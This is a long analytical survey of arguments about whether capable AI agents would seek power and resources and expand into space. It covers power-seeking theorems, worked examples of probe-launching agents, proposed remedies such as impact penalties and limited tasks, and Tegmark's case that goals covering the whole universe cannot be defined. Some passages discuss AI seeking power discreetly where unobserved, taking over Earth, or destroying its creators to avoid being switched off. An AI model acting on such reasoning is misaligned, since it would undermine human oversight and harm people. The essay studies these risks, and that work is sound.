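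In a small example, an agent has four possible permanent futures. One is shutdown, and the other three lie behind a door. The agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the futures. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent goes through the door in the other 18. If there were 999 futures behind the door, it would go through in 99.9 per cent of cases.

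The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of futures. If one set contains a copy of the other once its states are relabelled, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Neither space nor material resources appear in the theorem. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they offer no extended argument for this.

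### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom reasons that because resources would help with most goals, most agents would probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and risk to them. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources on the way, since stopping would delay the milk. Some reply that the costs of gathering resources would be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is assuming something about what the agent wants.

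Gallow then tests the thesis on an agent with randomly selected desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Over a series of choices, it leans towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or resources. For an agent deciding whether to launch a probe, these tendencies conflict, because a probe may allow more choices later but leaves a lot to chance.

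One-off choices are a poor test of whether resources matter, since resources are useful only for what an agent can do with them afterwards. Gallow also assumes that how much an agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other. On this assumption, an agent that loved a world with a million paperclips would be no more likely than any other agent to love a world with a million and one. But an agent with almost any recognisable goal would value similar worlds similarly.

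Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the best reply to Gallow. He compares positions by what an agent could bring about from each, including gambles. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

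Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what such an agent would choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The first position is better if only one outcome is bad, because the agent can guarantee a good outcome instead of having five chances in six of one. The second is better if only one outcome is good, because the agent has one chance in two of getting it instead of one in three.

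For this reason Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about agents in a world with many powerful rivals. He expects it to matter more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An unopposed agent with probes that take few resources to build would be closer to that position, though much of what it acquired would be too far away to be useful at home.

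In a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad distinguishes between something being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. He adds that it also matters how much the agent wants it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. For AI to be an existential threat in the way many fear, it would have to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that states can seek power without trying to wipe out every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

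This is a good objection to predictions of catastrophe, but a weaker one to predictions of expansion into space. Robbing a bank hurts people, but mining a lifeless asteroid around another star might not, so an agent with ordinary scruples could mine one without overriding any of them. Expansion and catastrophe could also happen separately, since an AI system might spread through the galaxy without threatening anyone, or take over Earth and never leave.

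Thorstad also objects to the counting of goals. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour entering it as favour either of the alternatives. Designers could then make AI systems safe just by telling them about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would notice that the states were all much the same and value them similarly, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it would choose. Likewise, a billion lifeless planets add at least a billion states, but they give an agent no reason to expand if it has no use for them.

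### Goals that come from training

Developers train AI systems on particular data and reward particular behaviour, rather than drawing goals at random from all the possible ones. The central issue is whether facts about most possible goals are evidence about the goals that training produces.

Thorstad thinks they are very weak evidence. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone shuffled his values, he might prefer to rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of shufflings in which he did something terrible. But a longer list of crimes doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. That depends on how he came to have his values, which the theorem doesn't cover.

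He expects training to give capable systems a fairly good understanding of what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it understood the objection, but much weaker evidence of how a system would behave on a long task with real resources, because a system that can describe the right choice may still not make it.

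Training can also turn the pursuit of resources from an instrumental goal into a final one. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But Thorstad argues that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the failure needed for a catastrophe.

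*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues from how systems are trained rather than from counting goals. Gaining power often leads to useful results, and trainers reward useful results. If they penalise the power-seeking they notice, they may inadvertently reward a system for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely. This is the best reply to Thorstad's point about training, because it gives a reason training itself might encourage power-seeking. The strength of this effect depends on the tasks and on how closely people supervise them.

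Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he accepts that they might be harmless. The theorems are most useful when people know nothing about an agent's goals. Knowledge of its training should count for much more than the theorems, especially if it indicates whether extra resources would always help the agent and how much it cares about the distant future.

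### Three agents and one launch

Three agents each have 100 units of resources, and each can spend 10 on a probe that has an even chance of working. If it works, it brings in a million units after a billion years, and if it fails, the 10 units are gone.

The linear agent's utility equals its total resources, so it always values another unit as much as the last. The levelling agent's utility is 1 − e^(−x/10), where x is its total resources, which rises quickly at first and then flattens just below 1. The discounting agent values resources as the linear agent does, but takes 1 per cent off their value for each year it waits for them.

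| Agent | Expected utility if it stays | Expected utility if it launches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 500,090 | Launch |
| Levelling | 0.999955 | 0.999938 | Stay |
| Discounting | 100 | 90, plus almost nothing | Stay |

The linear agent would launch even if the chance of success were only slightly better than 1 in 100,000. The levelling agent stays because it is already close to the most it could have, and losing 10 units would lower its utility more than an even chance of gaining a million would raise it. It would launch if the probe used 1 unit instead of 10, because launching would then have an expected utility of 0.999975. This illustrates Bostrom's argument that a goal that is almost satisfied can still justify launching a probe if the launch uses few enough resources.

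For the discounting agent, the payoff is multiplied by 0.99 raised to the power of a billion, a decimal with more than four million zeros before its first nonzero digit. Even if the probe brought in every atom in the observable universe, the discounted payoff would still be practically zero. But the agent would launch the probe if the million units arrived within 1,076 years.

Bostrom argues that discounting would not end expansion. Resources that a probe collects 100 million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources used to send it then, because the same discount applies to both. He mentions only in passing that the two may differ by a constant factor. That factor includes the wait between using resources on a probe and benefiting from it, which can matter a great deal.

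An agent that discounted the future at 1 per cent a year, and valued resources wherever they were, might spread across the Milky Way one star at a time but never set out for the Andromeda galaxy. At 80 per cent of light speed, a trip to a star eight light years away takes ten years. If it took another century to start producing anything there, the resources would keep about a third of their value. A trip to Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, would take more than 3 million years and divide the value of the resources there by about 10^13,600.

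### A million paperclips, and then another check

Even an agent whose final goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips might acquire resources without limit. Bostrom argues this in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, using the example of 32 paperclips. His 2014 book has a similar example with a million.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if there are at least a million good paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes them, counts them, and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has miscounted or that some are faulty. Another check, with any repairs, would reduce the chance of failure to 1 in a million, raising expected utility by 0.000999. The next would reduce it to 1 in a billion, raising expected utility by 0.000000999. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If the checks have no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking, and keep gathering resources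 to check more accurately.

As Bostrom says, the agent will keep checking only if the checks have no downside that matters to it. Even a small downside would stop it. If each check reduced its utility by 0.0001, the agent would make the first extra check and skip the next.

A deadline would also weaken an agent's reason to expand into space. If the goal is to have a million paperclips by noon on Friday, the agent gains nothing by checking them that afternoon, because its utility depends on how many paperclips there are, and confidence in the count matters only while it can still correct a mistake. It might still seize every machine in the neighbourhood on Thursday, but it would have no use for a probe that reached another star years later. Limiting a goal to a small region does less by itself, as Bostrom's example of an agent that cares only about its home planet shows.

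### Proposed remedies

An agent with a bounded utility function, one with a maximum value, can still have reason to expand. The levelling agent and the million-paperclip agent both have such a function, and both might launch probes if doing so took few enough resources. A bound limits how much an agent can gain, but the agent could still use a galaxy to secure the last tiny fraction.

An agent could instead accept any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Such an agent doesn't need to find the best plan, so it has no particular reason to expand, though it also has no particular reason not to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a powerful goal-seeking system to do the job would be a very reliable way to pass the threshold.

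Designers could also penalise an agent for changing the world too much. It would then maximise something like

task achieved − λ × impact

where impact measures how different the world is from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A self-replicating probe is an awkward case. A 30-gram replicator changes very little in the first year after launch, so a measure that covers one year would hardly register it. A measure that covers a billion years would register it, but would also have to include the remote effects of everything else the agent does, which nobody can predict.

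Penalising gains in power might avoid this problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. A self-replicating probe would increase that ability as soon as the agent had a working one, long before the probe reached another star.

The penalty would have to apply to anything the agent causes, including through other systems it builds. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro suggested that an AI given an aversion to modifying itself might build another agent to do what it wouldn't do. A penalty on results would avoid that loophole, since the agent would lose utility whichever system did the work, but it would still depend on measuring the results correctly.

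Limited tasks look more promising for preventing expansion into space, because an agent with a short deadline and few permitted actions has little use for another planet. An ordinary chess program only chooses among moves on a board, so it has no reason to protect its power supply or steal money. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its goal is to win as many games as possible in the real world, and it can consider any means of doing so.

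However, people may want systems with fewer limits. Tarsney notes that AI systems able to carry out complex plans on their own could have enormous economic value. Many of those plans would take a long time and need a wide choice of actions. The more time and choice a system has, the less the limits on its task protect against the behaviour Omohundro described.

### Motives in a whole civilisation

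A remedy that works for one system doesn't bind anyone else's. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the motives that might lead a civilisation, or some group within it, to launch probes towards other galaxies. They list five:

- Some groups would want to settle space. These might include space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want to spread as much value as possible.
- Others would want to escape from a dominant group. Because space is expanding, a fast enough craft with a head start could get so far ahead that nobody could ever catch it.
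- A dominant group might spread first to prevent others from settling or escaping. It could fill the universe with "police probes" that kept watch and otherwise left everything alone.
- A civilisation might spread to survive disasters. One that lived around a few stars could fall victim to a supernova, and one confined to a single galaxy could destroy itself in a war.
- A civilisation might claim the universe to keep it out of the hands of another civilisation.

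Most of these motives don't require an open-ended goal. A group with modest aims might still want to escape or to survive, and police probes could occupy a billion galaxies without using much of their resources. Escape would also benefit an agent as soon as its craft was out of reach, so it could appeal even to one that discounted the future heavily.

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a civilisation with the resources of one or several stars would have strong reasons to launch such a project. A small group could act alone more easily if it needed fewer probes and the replicators were lighter. A group that only wanted to escape would need a few probes. Sending heavy replicators to every galaxy in range would take the energy of thousands of years of sunlight, which a small group would struggle to collect without the consent of everyone else who uses the Sun.

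## Arguments that a rational machine would wait, stay small or spread quietly

Some writers accept that a capable machine could expand into space but expect it to leave most of space alone. It might wait for a colder universe, concentrate on computing close to home, see no point in expansion, or send out only a few small probes. Most of these ideas began as answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations. Such an answer must hold for every civilisation near enough and old enough for us to have seen signs of it, so an idea can fail to resolve the paradox and still be right about one machine built on Earth.

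### Waiting for a colder universe

Some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hottest months. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilisations might do the same until the universe has cooled, because each joule would then allow far more computing.

Their reasoning starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing information can take. A bit of memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Entropy is a measure of disorder, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0 removes that entropy from the memory. Total entropy never falls, so at least as much has to appear somewhere else, and adding an amount of entropy S to surroundings at temperature T takes T × S of heat. Erasing one bit therefore takes at least

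E = kT ln 2

A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means storing its intermediate results, writing out the answer and then running the steps in reverse. But it still has to correct errors, and the corrections fill memory that it must eventually erase.

For a machine that sheds its heat into space, T is the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow from the early universe. It is now about 2.7 kelvin and falls as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will drop below 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin, the temperature of a much weaker radiation that comes from the accelerating expansion. That radiation stays at the same temperature, so waiting longer would gain nothing. One joule can erase about 4 × 10^22 bits today and 4 × 10^52 then, or 10^30 times as many. Sandberg and colleagues point out that Earth's mass, converted into energy then, would power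 more computing than the mass of the whole observable universe converted now. Waiting would also waste little, since a typical star gives off less than a thousandth of its mass as energy in its lifetime.

The factor of 10^30 is an upper limit. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. Sandberg and colleagues treat a system at that temperature as more realistic, and it would improve on today by a factor of about 300 million. Even that requires matter to last more than 10^44 years. If protons decay, a civilisation might have to use up the ordinary matter of its supercluster (a group of galaxy clusters) within 10^33 years. Its waste heat would then keep it at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin, reducing the factor to about 400,000. The paper gives 10^80 erasures for this case, but its figures for power and temperature give about 10^90.

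Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the entropy doesn't have to go into the background radiation. A computer could run an engine between a hot body and a cold one, use the work to erase bits, and push the entropy into the cold body. It could continue until the two bodies reached the same temperature. The number of bits it could erase is

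(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is the most they can hold with the same energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula. The universe today is full of matter at different temperatures, so a civilisation could use those differences now and lose nothing by not waiting.

Waiting would pay only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to a single temperature. It would then have to erase bits by letting heat flow out to the background. For a store of matter with heat capacity C, it could erase

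N = C/(k ln 2) × (r − 1 − ln r)

bits, where r is the store's temperature divided by the background's. Suppose the store is at 100 kelvin. If the background is at 10 kelvin, the bracket comes to 6.7. If the civilisation waits until the background is at 1 kelvin, it comes to 94.4, which is 14 times as much. Starting at 10 kelvin and carrying on as the background cools would gain almost nothing extra, because the store would never again be much warmer than its surroundings.

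Bennett and colleagues argue that even at that stage, a civilisation could box in some of the background radiation and use it as another cold body, for as long as it could find matter to make boxes. The cooling of the universe would then give the civilisation an extra reason to seize matter, including matter that would otherwise be useless. Bennett and colleagues built their own model of the effect because the original paper didn't specify one, and they say a more realistic cosmology might change what happens in the far future. Their point about the present looks right, because it requires only that some matter is still out of equilibrium.

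Both papers describe civilisations that take resources first, so this dispute matters less for expansion than it might seem. In Sandberg and colleagues' scenario, the civilisation spreads out, gains control of its raw materials and only then goes to sleep. They mention in a footnote that a civilisation with a bounded utility function might be content to wait at home, but they think this would be risky if others were expanding.

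The agent that waits in this way wants as much total computing as possible and barely discounts the future. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a 10^30-fold gain would justify waiting only about 6,900 years. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a civilisation could pause itself, so that a trillion years would feel like an instant. This helps if the agent discounts by the time it experiences, but an agent that discounts by calendar time would still refuse to wait.

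One difficulty with aestivation as an answer to the Fermi paradox is that a single impatient civilisation, or one group within it, could expand while the others slept. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that sleepers would leave machines on guard to stop anyone from wasting the resources, perhaps by banning self-replicating probes. One old civilisation could then keep a whole region quiet, even if others there wanted to expand.

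### Staying small and dense

The futurist John Smart published the transcension hypothesis in 2012. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes it as the proposal that advanced civilisations turn inwards, towards dense and efficient computing, instead of outwards towards colonies. Smart made a stronger claim in the title of his paper, that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably leave our universe".

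The practical argument for staying compact is that signals travel between nearby parts faster. Light crosses a one-metre computer in about 3 billionths of a second but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. While a machine waited for one reply from that star, a signal could cross the computer and return about 4 × 10^16 times. A colony there could help with a very long calculation that divides into separate parts, but it would be useless for thinking that needs constant communication between the colony and the original machine.

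A colony might also fall behind its home civilisation. The essay *exponential solitude* describes civilisations whose development keeps accelerating, so that a million-year gap between neighbours would be insurmountable and would keep widening. A colony that began with a few kilograms of equipment would have a similar problem with its home, because by the time news of an invention reached it, the senders would have moved on to something else.

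Dense computers also run hotter, which makes them less efficient. If a sphere radiates its waste heat at a fixed power, making it a hundred times smaller across makes it ten times hotter, and it can then erase only a tenth as many bits per joule. Sandberg and colleagues find a similar trade-off with speed. A civilisation that used its energy 10,000 times more slowly would do about ten times as much computing in total. An agent would therefore choose a small, hot machine if it wanted to finish thinking soon, or a large, cold and very slow one if it wanted to do as much thinking as possible.

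The main objection to staying small is that growth within the solar system would eventually stop. If industry grew at the 1 per cent a year that Dyson used, within a few thousand years it would need more power than the Sun produces. Better designs would help only until they reached physical limits. After that, any further resources would have to come from far away and would arrive late. The delay would be a good reason to forgo them only if the machine heavily discounted the future or had a better use for the launch energy.

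Distant matter could also be useful to a machine that keeps everything in one place. Sandberg and colleagues estimate how much mass a civilisation could bring home if it spread at the speed of light and converted some of what it found into energy for the return journey. It could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, or 7.7 per cent of the mass within reach. If gas and dark matter couldn't power the trip, the yield would be about a hundred times lower, with further losses from escaping the gravity of distant clusters. A preference for dense computing can therefore be a reason to expand, because it determines where the machine will use its resources but doesn't limit how many it will seek.

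The argument for staying small is stronger for goals that depend on contact. A message would take 326 million years to cross a supercluster-sized civilisation of the kind Sandberg and colleagues describe, and the expansion of space will eventually cut off all contact between superclusters. Settlements that far away are worth little to an agent that values only knowledge its whole civilisation shares, but distance does not reduce the value of happy lives or beautiful places to an agent that values them wherever they are.

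Ivliev replies that a civilisation could put nearly all its resources into computing at home and still use a tiny fraction for probes. To explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, the transcension hypothesis would need every civilisation to forgo even those probes, which is presumably why Smart's "invariably" matters. A prediction that one machine would spend most of its effort at home doesn't require all civilisations to behave the same way.

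### Declining to expand

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov gave a different reason for machines to stay at home. As Ivliev summarises the argument, civilisations become too complex for people to steer and hand more of their largest decisions to AI. If people wanted a galactic empire mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would drop the plan. Rudolf Albrecht had similarly suggested in 1988 that the technology needed for going into space could change people's motives for going, and that they might become passengers in systems they had built.

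Popov's argument is convincing where expansion is a poor means to something else. If a government wanted to settle another star to make its citizens happier, an AI might work out that settlement wouldn't do so and recommend something better. But people can also want prestige for its own sake. Rationality, in the sense decision theorists use, means choosing well given a goal, and it doesn't rule out goals for being romantic. An AI that served people who loved the idea of a galactic empire would have reason to build one efficiently. The AI would reach Popov's result only if it served some other goal, and being more rational wouldn't by itself give it one. Several of the motives Armstrong and Sandberg list, such as escaping a dominant group, also have nothing to do with prestige.

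Rees and Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might not be expansionist because it need not follow the laws of evolution. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to destroy its creators is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. That objection applies only to AIs that destroyed their creators, and it depends on aggression being a fixed trait. An AI might destroy its creators because they could switch it off, and still have a goal that one planet's resources would satisfy.

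The harder problem for any theory that civilisations choose not to expand is that all of them must make the same choice. Suppose each civilisation has a 99 per cent chance of staying at home, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay is 90 per cent with ten civilisations, 37 per cent with a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand. Ivliev makes this objection to Popov, and adds that AI does not make different civilisations value the same things. Capable machines could all follow the same reasoning, so their choices might not be independent, but machines with different goals will still choose differently. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems with different owners on Earth, unless someone can stop any that try to expand.

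In Ivliev's summary of Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's 2009 sustainability argument, civilisations that expand too quickly may collapse, while sustainable ones expand slowly or not at all. The argument doesn't require civilisations to agree to limit their expansion, because collapse would remove those that expanded too quickly.

A rough calculation shows that expanding into space can't sustain exponential growth for long. Ivliev counts about 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light years that a probe could visit. Suppose a civilisation already uses all the energy of its own star and its needs grow by 1 per cent a year. Even if it took over new stars at the speed of light, and stars were equally common in every direction, its needs would overtake its supply after about 1,800 years, because they grow exponentially while the volume it can reach grows only as the cube of the time.

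However, a civilisation can give up exponential growth and still expand. Ivliev thinks that sustainability may take the form of slow, low-powered expansion. A probe at 1 per cent of light speed could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. A civilisation that advanced a hundred times more slowly, perhaps because it made long stops at each star, would still need only a tenth of the galaxy's age. The sustainability argument is good evidence against rapid expansion to meet growing demand, but it gives a patient machine little reason not to expand slowly.

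### Spreading quietly

Ivliev's own view is that a rational AI would reject the empire and still send some probes, to serve as backups and observatories. They could carry scientific records, genomes and instructions for rebuilding, and spend most of their time dormant. His example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed. Its kinetic energy is

½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10^6 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^13 joules

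or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Ivliev compares this to a few hours' output from one square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun. That is a little generous. Such a collector receives about 1.4 gigawatts of sunlight, so it would need nine hours at perfect efficiency, and more than a day at the one-third efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

Ivliev suggests launching about one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to send one to each system within 100 light years. The whole programme would take only 4.5 × 10^17 joules, about one part in three trillion of the energy needed for Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion plan.

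His figure leaves out braking, but braking is also much easier at low speed. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion engine, a probe stopping from 1 per cent of light speed would start braking with 1.13 times its final mass, compared with 450,000 times from 80 per cent. No such engine exists, and one small enough for a 10-kilogram probe might be especially hard to build.

The probe's abilities on arrival are much less certain. Ivliev has each successful probe build two or three more from local materials, which would give between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. He regards this as far less demanding than full self-replication, but making two copies is hardly easier than making two hundred if each copy has to be complete. A probe that couldn't make computer chips would have to carry enough for all its descendants, and the supply would run out after a few generations.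 The smaller programme avoids this difficulty because factories at home could build all 10,000 probes.

Copying is also dangerous because, as Sagan and Newman warned, probes could multiply without limit and infect the galaxy. Ivliev proposes strict limits on copying, local audits and a way for the launching civilisation to shut down any probe. A shutdown order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light years away, so the limits and audits would have to work on their own.

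To show that backups are worthwhile, Ivliev offers a simple test:

pV > c

Here p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place. V is the value the civilisation places on surviving and on preserving its knowledge and living things, and c is the share of its energy that the backups would take. Since c is tiny, he concludes that some risk and some concern for its future are enough reason for a cautious civilisation to send at least a few probes.

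The test leaves out the possibility that a backup fails, and any new danger that comes from sending it. If q is the chance that a backup preserves what the civilisation values, and D is the expected loss from new dangers, measured in the same units as c, the condition becomes

pqV > c + D

p should also cover only disasters that a store elsewhere in the solar system wouldn't survive. If an asteroid hit Earth, a vault on the Moon would serve as well as one at another star. With these changes, a very low c alone no longer settles the matter.

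*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) gives a reason to think D could be very large. Some disasters, such as runaway self-replicating machines or vacuum decay (a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy everything it reached), might destroy a whole galactic civilisation, so a backup at another star would be no protection. Settling more stars would create more independent groups that could set one off. If each group has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any century, the chance over 10,000 years is about 1 in 10,000 with one group and about 63 per cent with 10,000 groups. JordanStone thinks only extremely widespread and effective governance could prevent such a disaster.

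The argument applies much better to settlements than to archives. A sealed store of data on an asteroid can't set off anything. A probe that can rebuild a civilisation might eventually rebuild one, which would add another independent group. But that ability also makes the probe a good backup, so raising q tends to raise D.

Ivliev's argument, unlike Popov's, doesn't require every civilisation to make the same choice, since one old civilisation could send probes through a large region. But it assumes that the machine cares about preserving life and knowledge over very long periods, and that distant copies count as preserving them. Whether the machine spreads quietly also depends on its goal. A machine that wants a safe archive has almost achieved its goal after a few successful launches, and has little reason to do anything conspicuous when its probes arrive. A machine with an open-ended goal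 could send the same 10-kilogram probe using the same energy, and have it start dismantling planets as soon as it could.

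## Whether a goal for the whole universe can be defined

A machine with an open-ended goal needs some way to tell which of two futures serves the goal better. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in 2014 that nobody yet knows how to provide this for a goal covering the whole universe, at least not with results that people would want. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary tasks, such as winning a game of chess, have well-defined goals because their time and setting are limited.
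2. A goal for the entire future of life has no limits except the laws of physics, which nobody fully knows. Quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal of this size would specify the arrangement of every particle at the end of time.
3. There may be no well-defined end of time, and an arrangement that the machine reached earlier usually wouldn't last.
4. Words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" express preferences that evolution gave to humans, so they may have no exact definition in terms of particles.
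5. Physics does provide some exactly definable quantities, but nobody has a reason to think that maximising one of them would keep humanity alive.
6. So nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) similarly points out that the everyday concepts "happiness", "humans" and "being alive" depend on abstractions that are hard to express in fundamental physics.

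Tegmark adds that a function measuring goodness would have to give a value to more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) of possible arrangements. It could do this by applying a rule, as a chess program does when it scores a position that nobody has ever seen. It is harder to find a rule that people would accept in every case, because most of the possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has any experience of judging how good they are.

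### What maximising a physical quantity would do

Tegmark lists five quantities that he thinks are probably definable in terms of particles. A machine that maximised any of them would do strange things:

- The share of all matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. A machine maximising the human share would turn planets and stars into bodies, with no reason to give them anything to do. It could also raise the share by destroying other matter.
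- Causal entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many different futures remain open. The machine would gather resources but avoid using them for anything it couldn't undo, like someone who saves for a lifetime and never buys anything.
- The AI's ability to predict the future. The machine could build larger computers, but it could also make the future easier to predict. A cold, empty region is very predictable, and a city isn't.
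- The computing capacity of the universe. The machine would turn matter into computers and wouldn't care what they computed, or whether anyone ever switched them on.
- The amount of consciousness, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies with integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole. Tegmark asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering would really be better than 9 billion happy ones.

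He also rules out entropy. Without gravity, a closed system eventually reaches maximum entropy by itself, at which point it is uniform and unchanging.

Some of these quantities are less exact than they look. Someone would have to decide whether a dead or heavily mutated bacterium still counted as *E. coli*. The computing goal could mean the greatest capacity at one moment or the most computing over all time. Sandberg and colleagues' argument for waiting until the universe is colder applies only to the second.

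Tegmark suspects that humans aren't the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligence with an exact goal could do better by eliminating them. This is plausible for most of his list, but it doesn't follow for every goal that physics can define. A designer could tell a machine to maximise computing capacity outside the solar system and leave the matter inside it alone. That goal is about as definable as the one without the exception, and eliminating people would violate it. But it wouldn't give the machine any reason to do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

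### Taking thermodynamics as a guide

Some people have seriously proposed following a physical tendency. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), who write under pseudonyms, explain its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter behaves when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy. They take this work to show that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. They give life, intelligence and capitalism as examples.

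They want people to follow this "will of the universe" by helping civilisation find and use more energy. Since most free energy lies beyond the solar system, they conclude that civilisation should seek resources there, and that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics behind the movement, accepts England's derivation but argues that it supports much less than this. England's result applies to systems that receive energy from outside, as Earth does from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. Even for such systems, energy dissipation is only one of four terms that determine which state is more likely. A patch of soil turns sunlight into heat whether or not a tree grows on it. Mercury, which is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, receives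 roughly as much sunlight in total and has no life.

The essay also objects that a tendency being natural isn't a reason to promote it, since high infant mortality was also natural and people chose to resist it. And if the tendency were as strong as gravity, nobody would need encouragement to follow it.

The proposal is also flawed as a goal for a machine. Jezos and bayeslord sometimes write of turning free energy into entropy and sometimes of turning it into "utility". A machine built only to increase entropy could drop stars into black holes, which have far more entropy than stars of the same mass, and it would need no civilisation to do so. If the machine were meant to produce utility instead, someone would have to define utility for it, which is the problem Tegmark started with.

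### When a better model of the world undoes a goal

Tegmark also thinks that a goal that seems clear can lose its meaning as a machine learns more. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. He suspects that a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life could fail in the same way.

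Bostrom's argument that an agent will protect its goal doesn't solve this problem, because the AI could keep the goal and still have nothing to apply it to. But for an agent that maximises expected utility, the outcome is clearer than Tegmark suggests. Suppose the AI still thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that souls exist. A plan that would save 1,000 souls if they exist then saves 0.001 souls in expectation, and a plan that would save 500 saves 0.0005. The AI prefers the first plan, as it did before the discovery, and would probably carry on filling churches. Its options would all be worth the same only if it became completely certain that there were no souls.

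de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties in terms of which it describes the world. Losing faith in God is a human example, according to LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, an entry in the wiki of a discussion site about reasoning and AI. De Blanc's own example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all.

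De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. The translation can be uncertain, so it gives probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

Here s is a state in the new model, t is a state in the old one, and φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to t. The sum is over all states in the old model.

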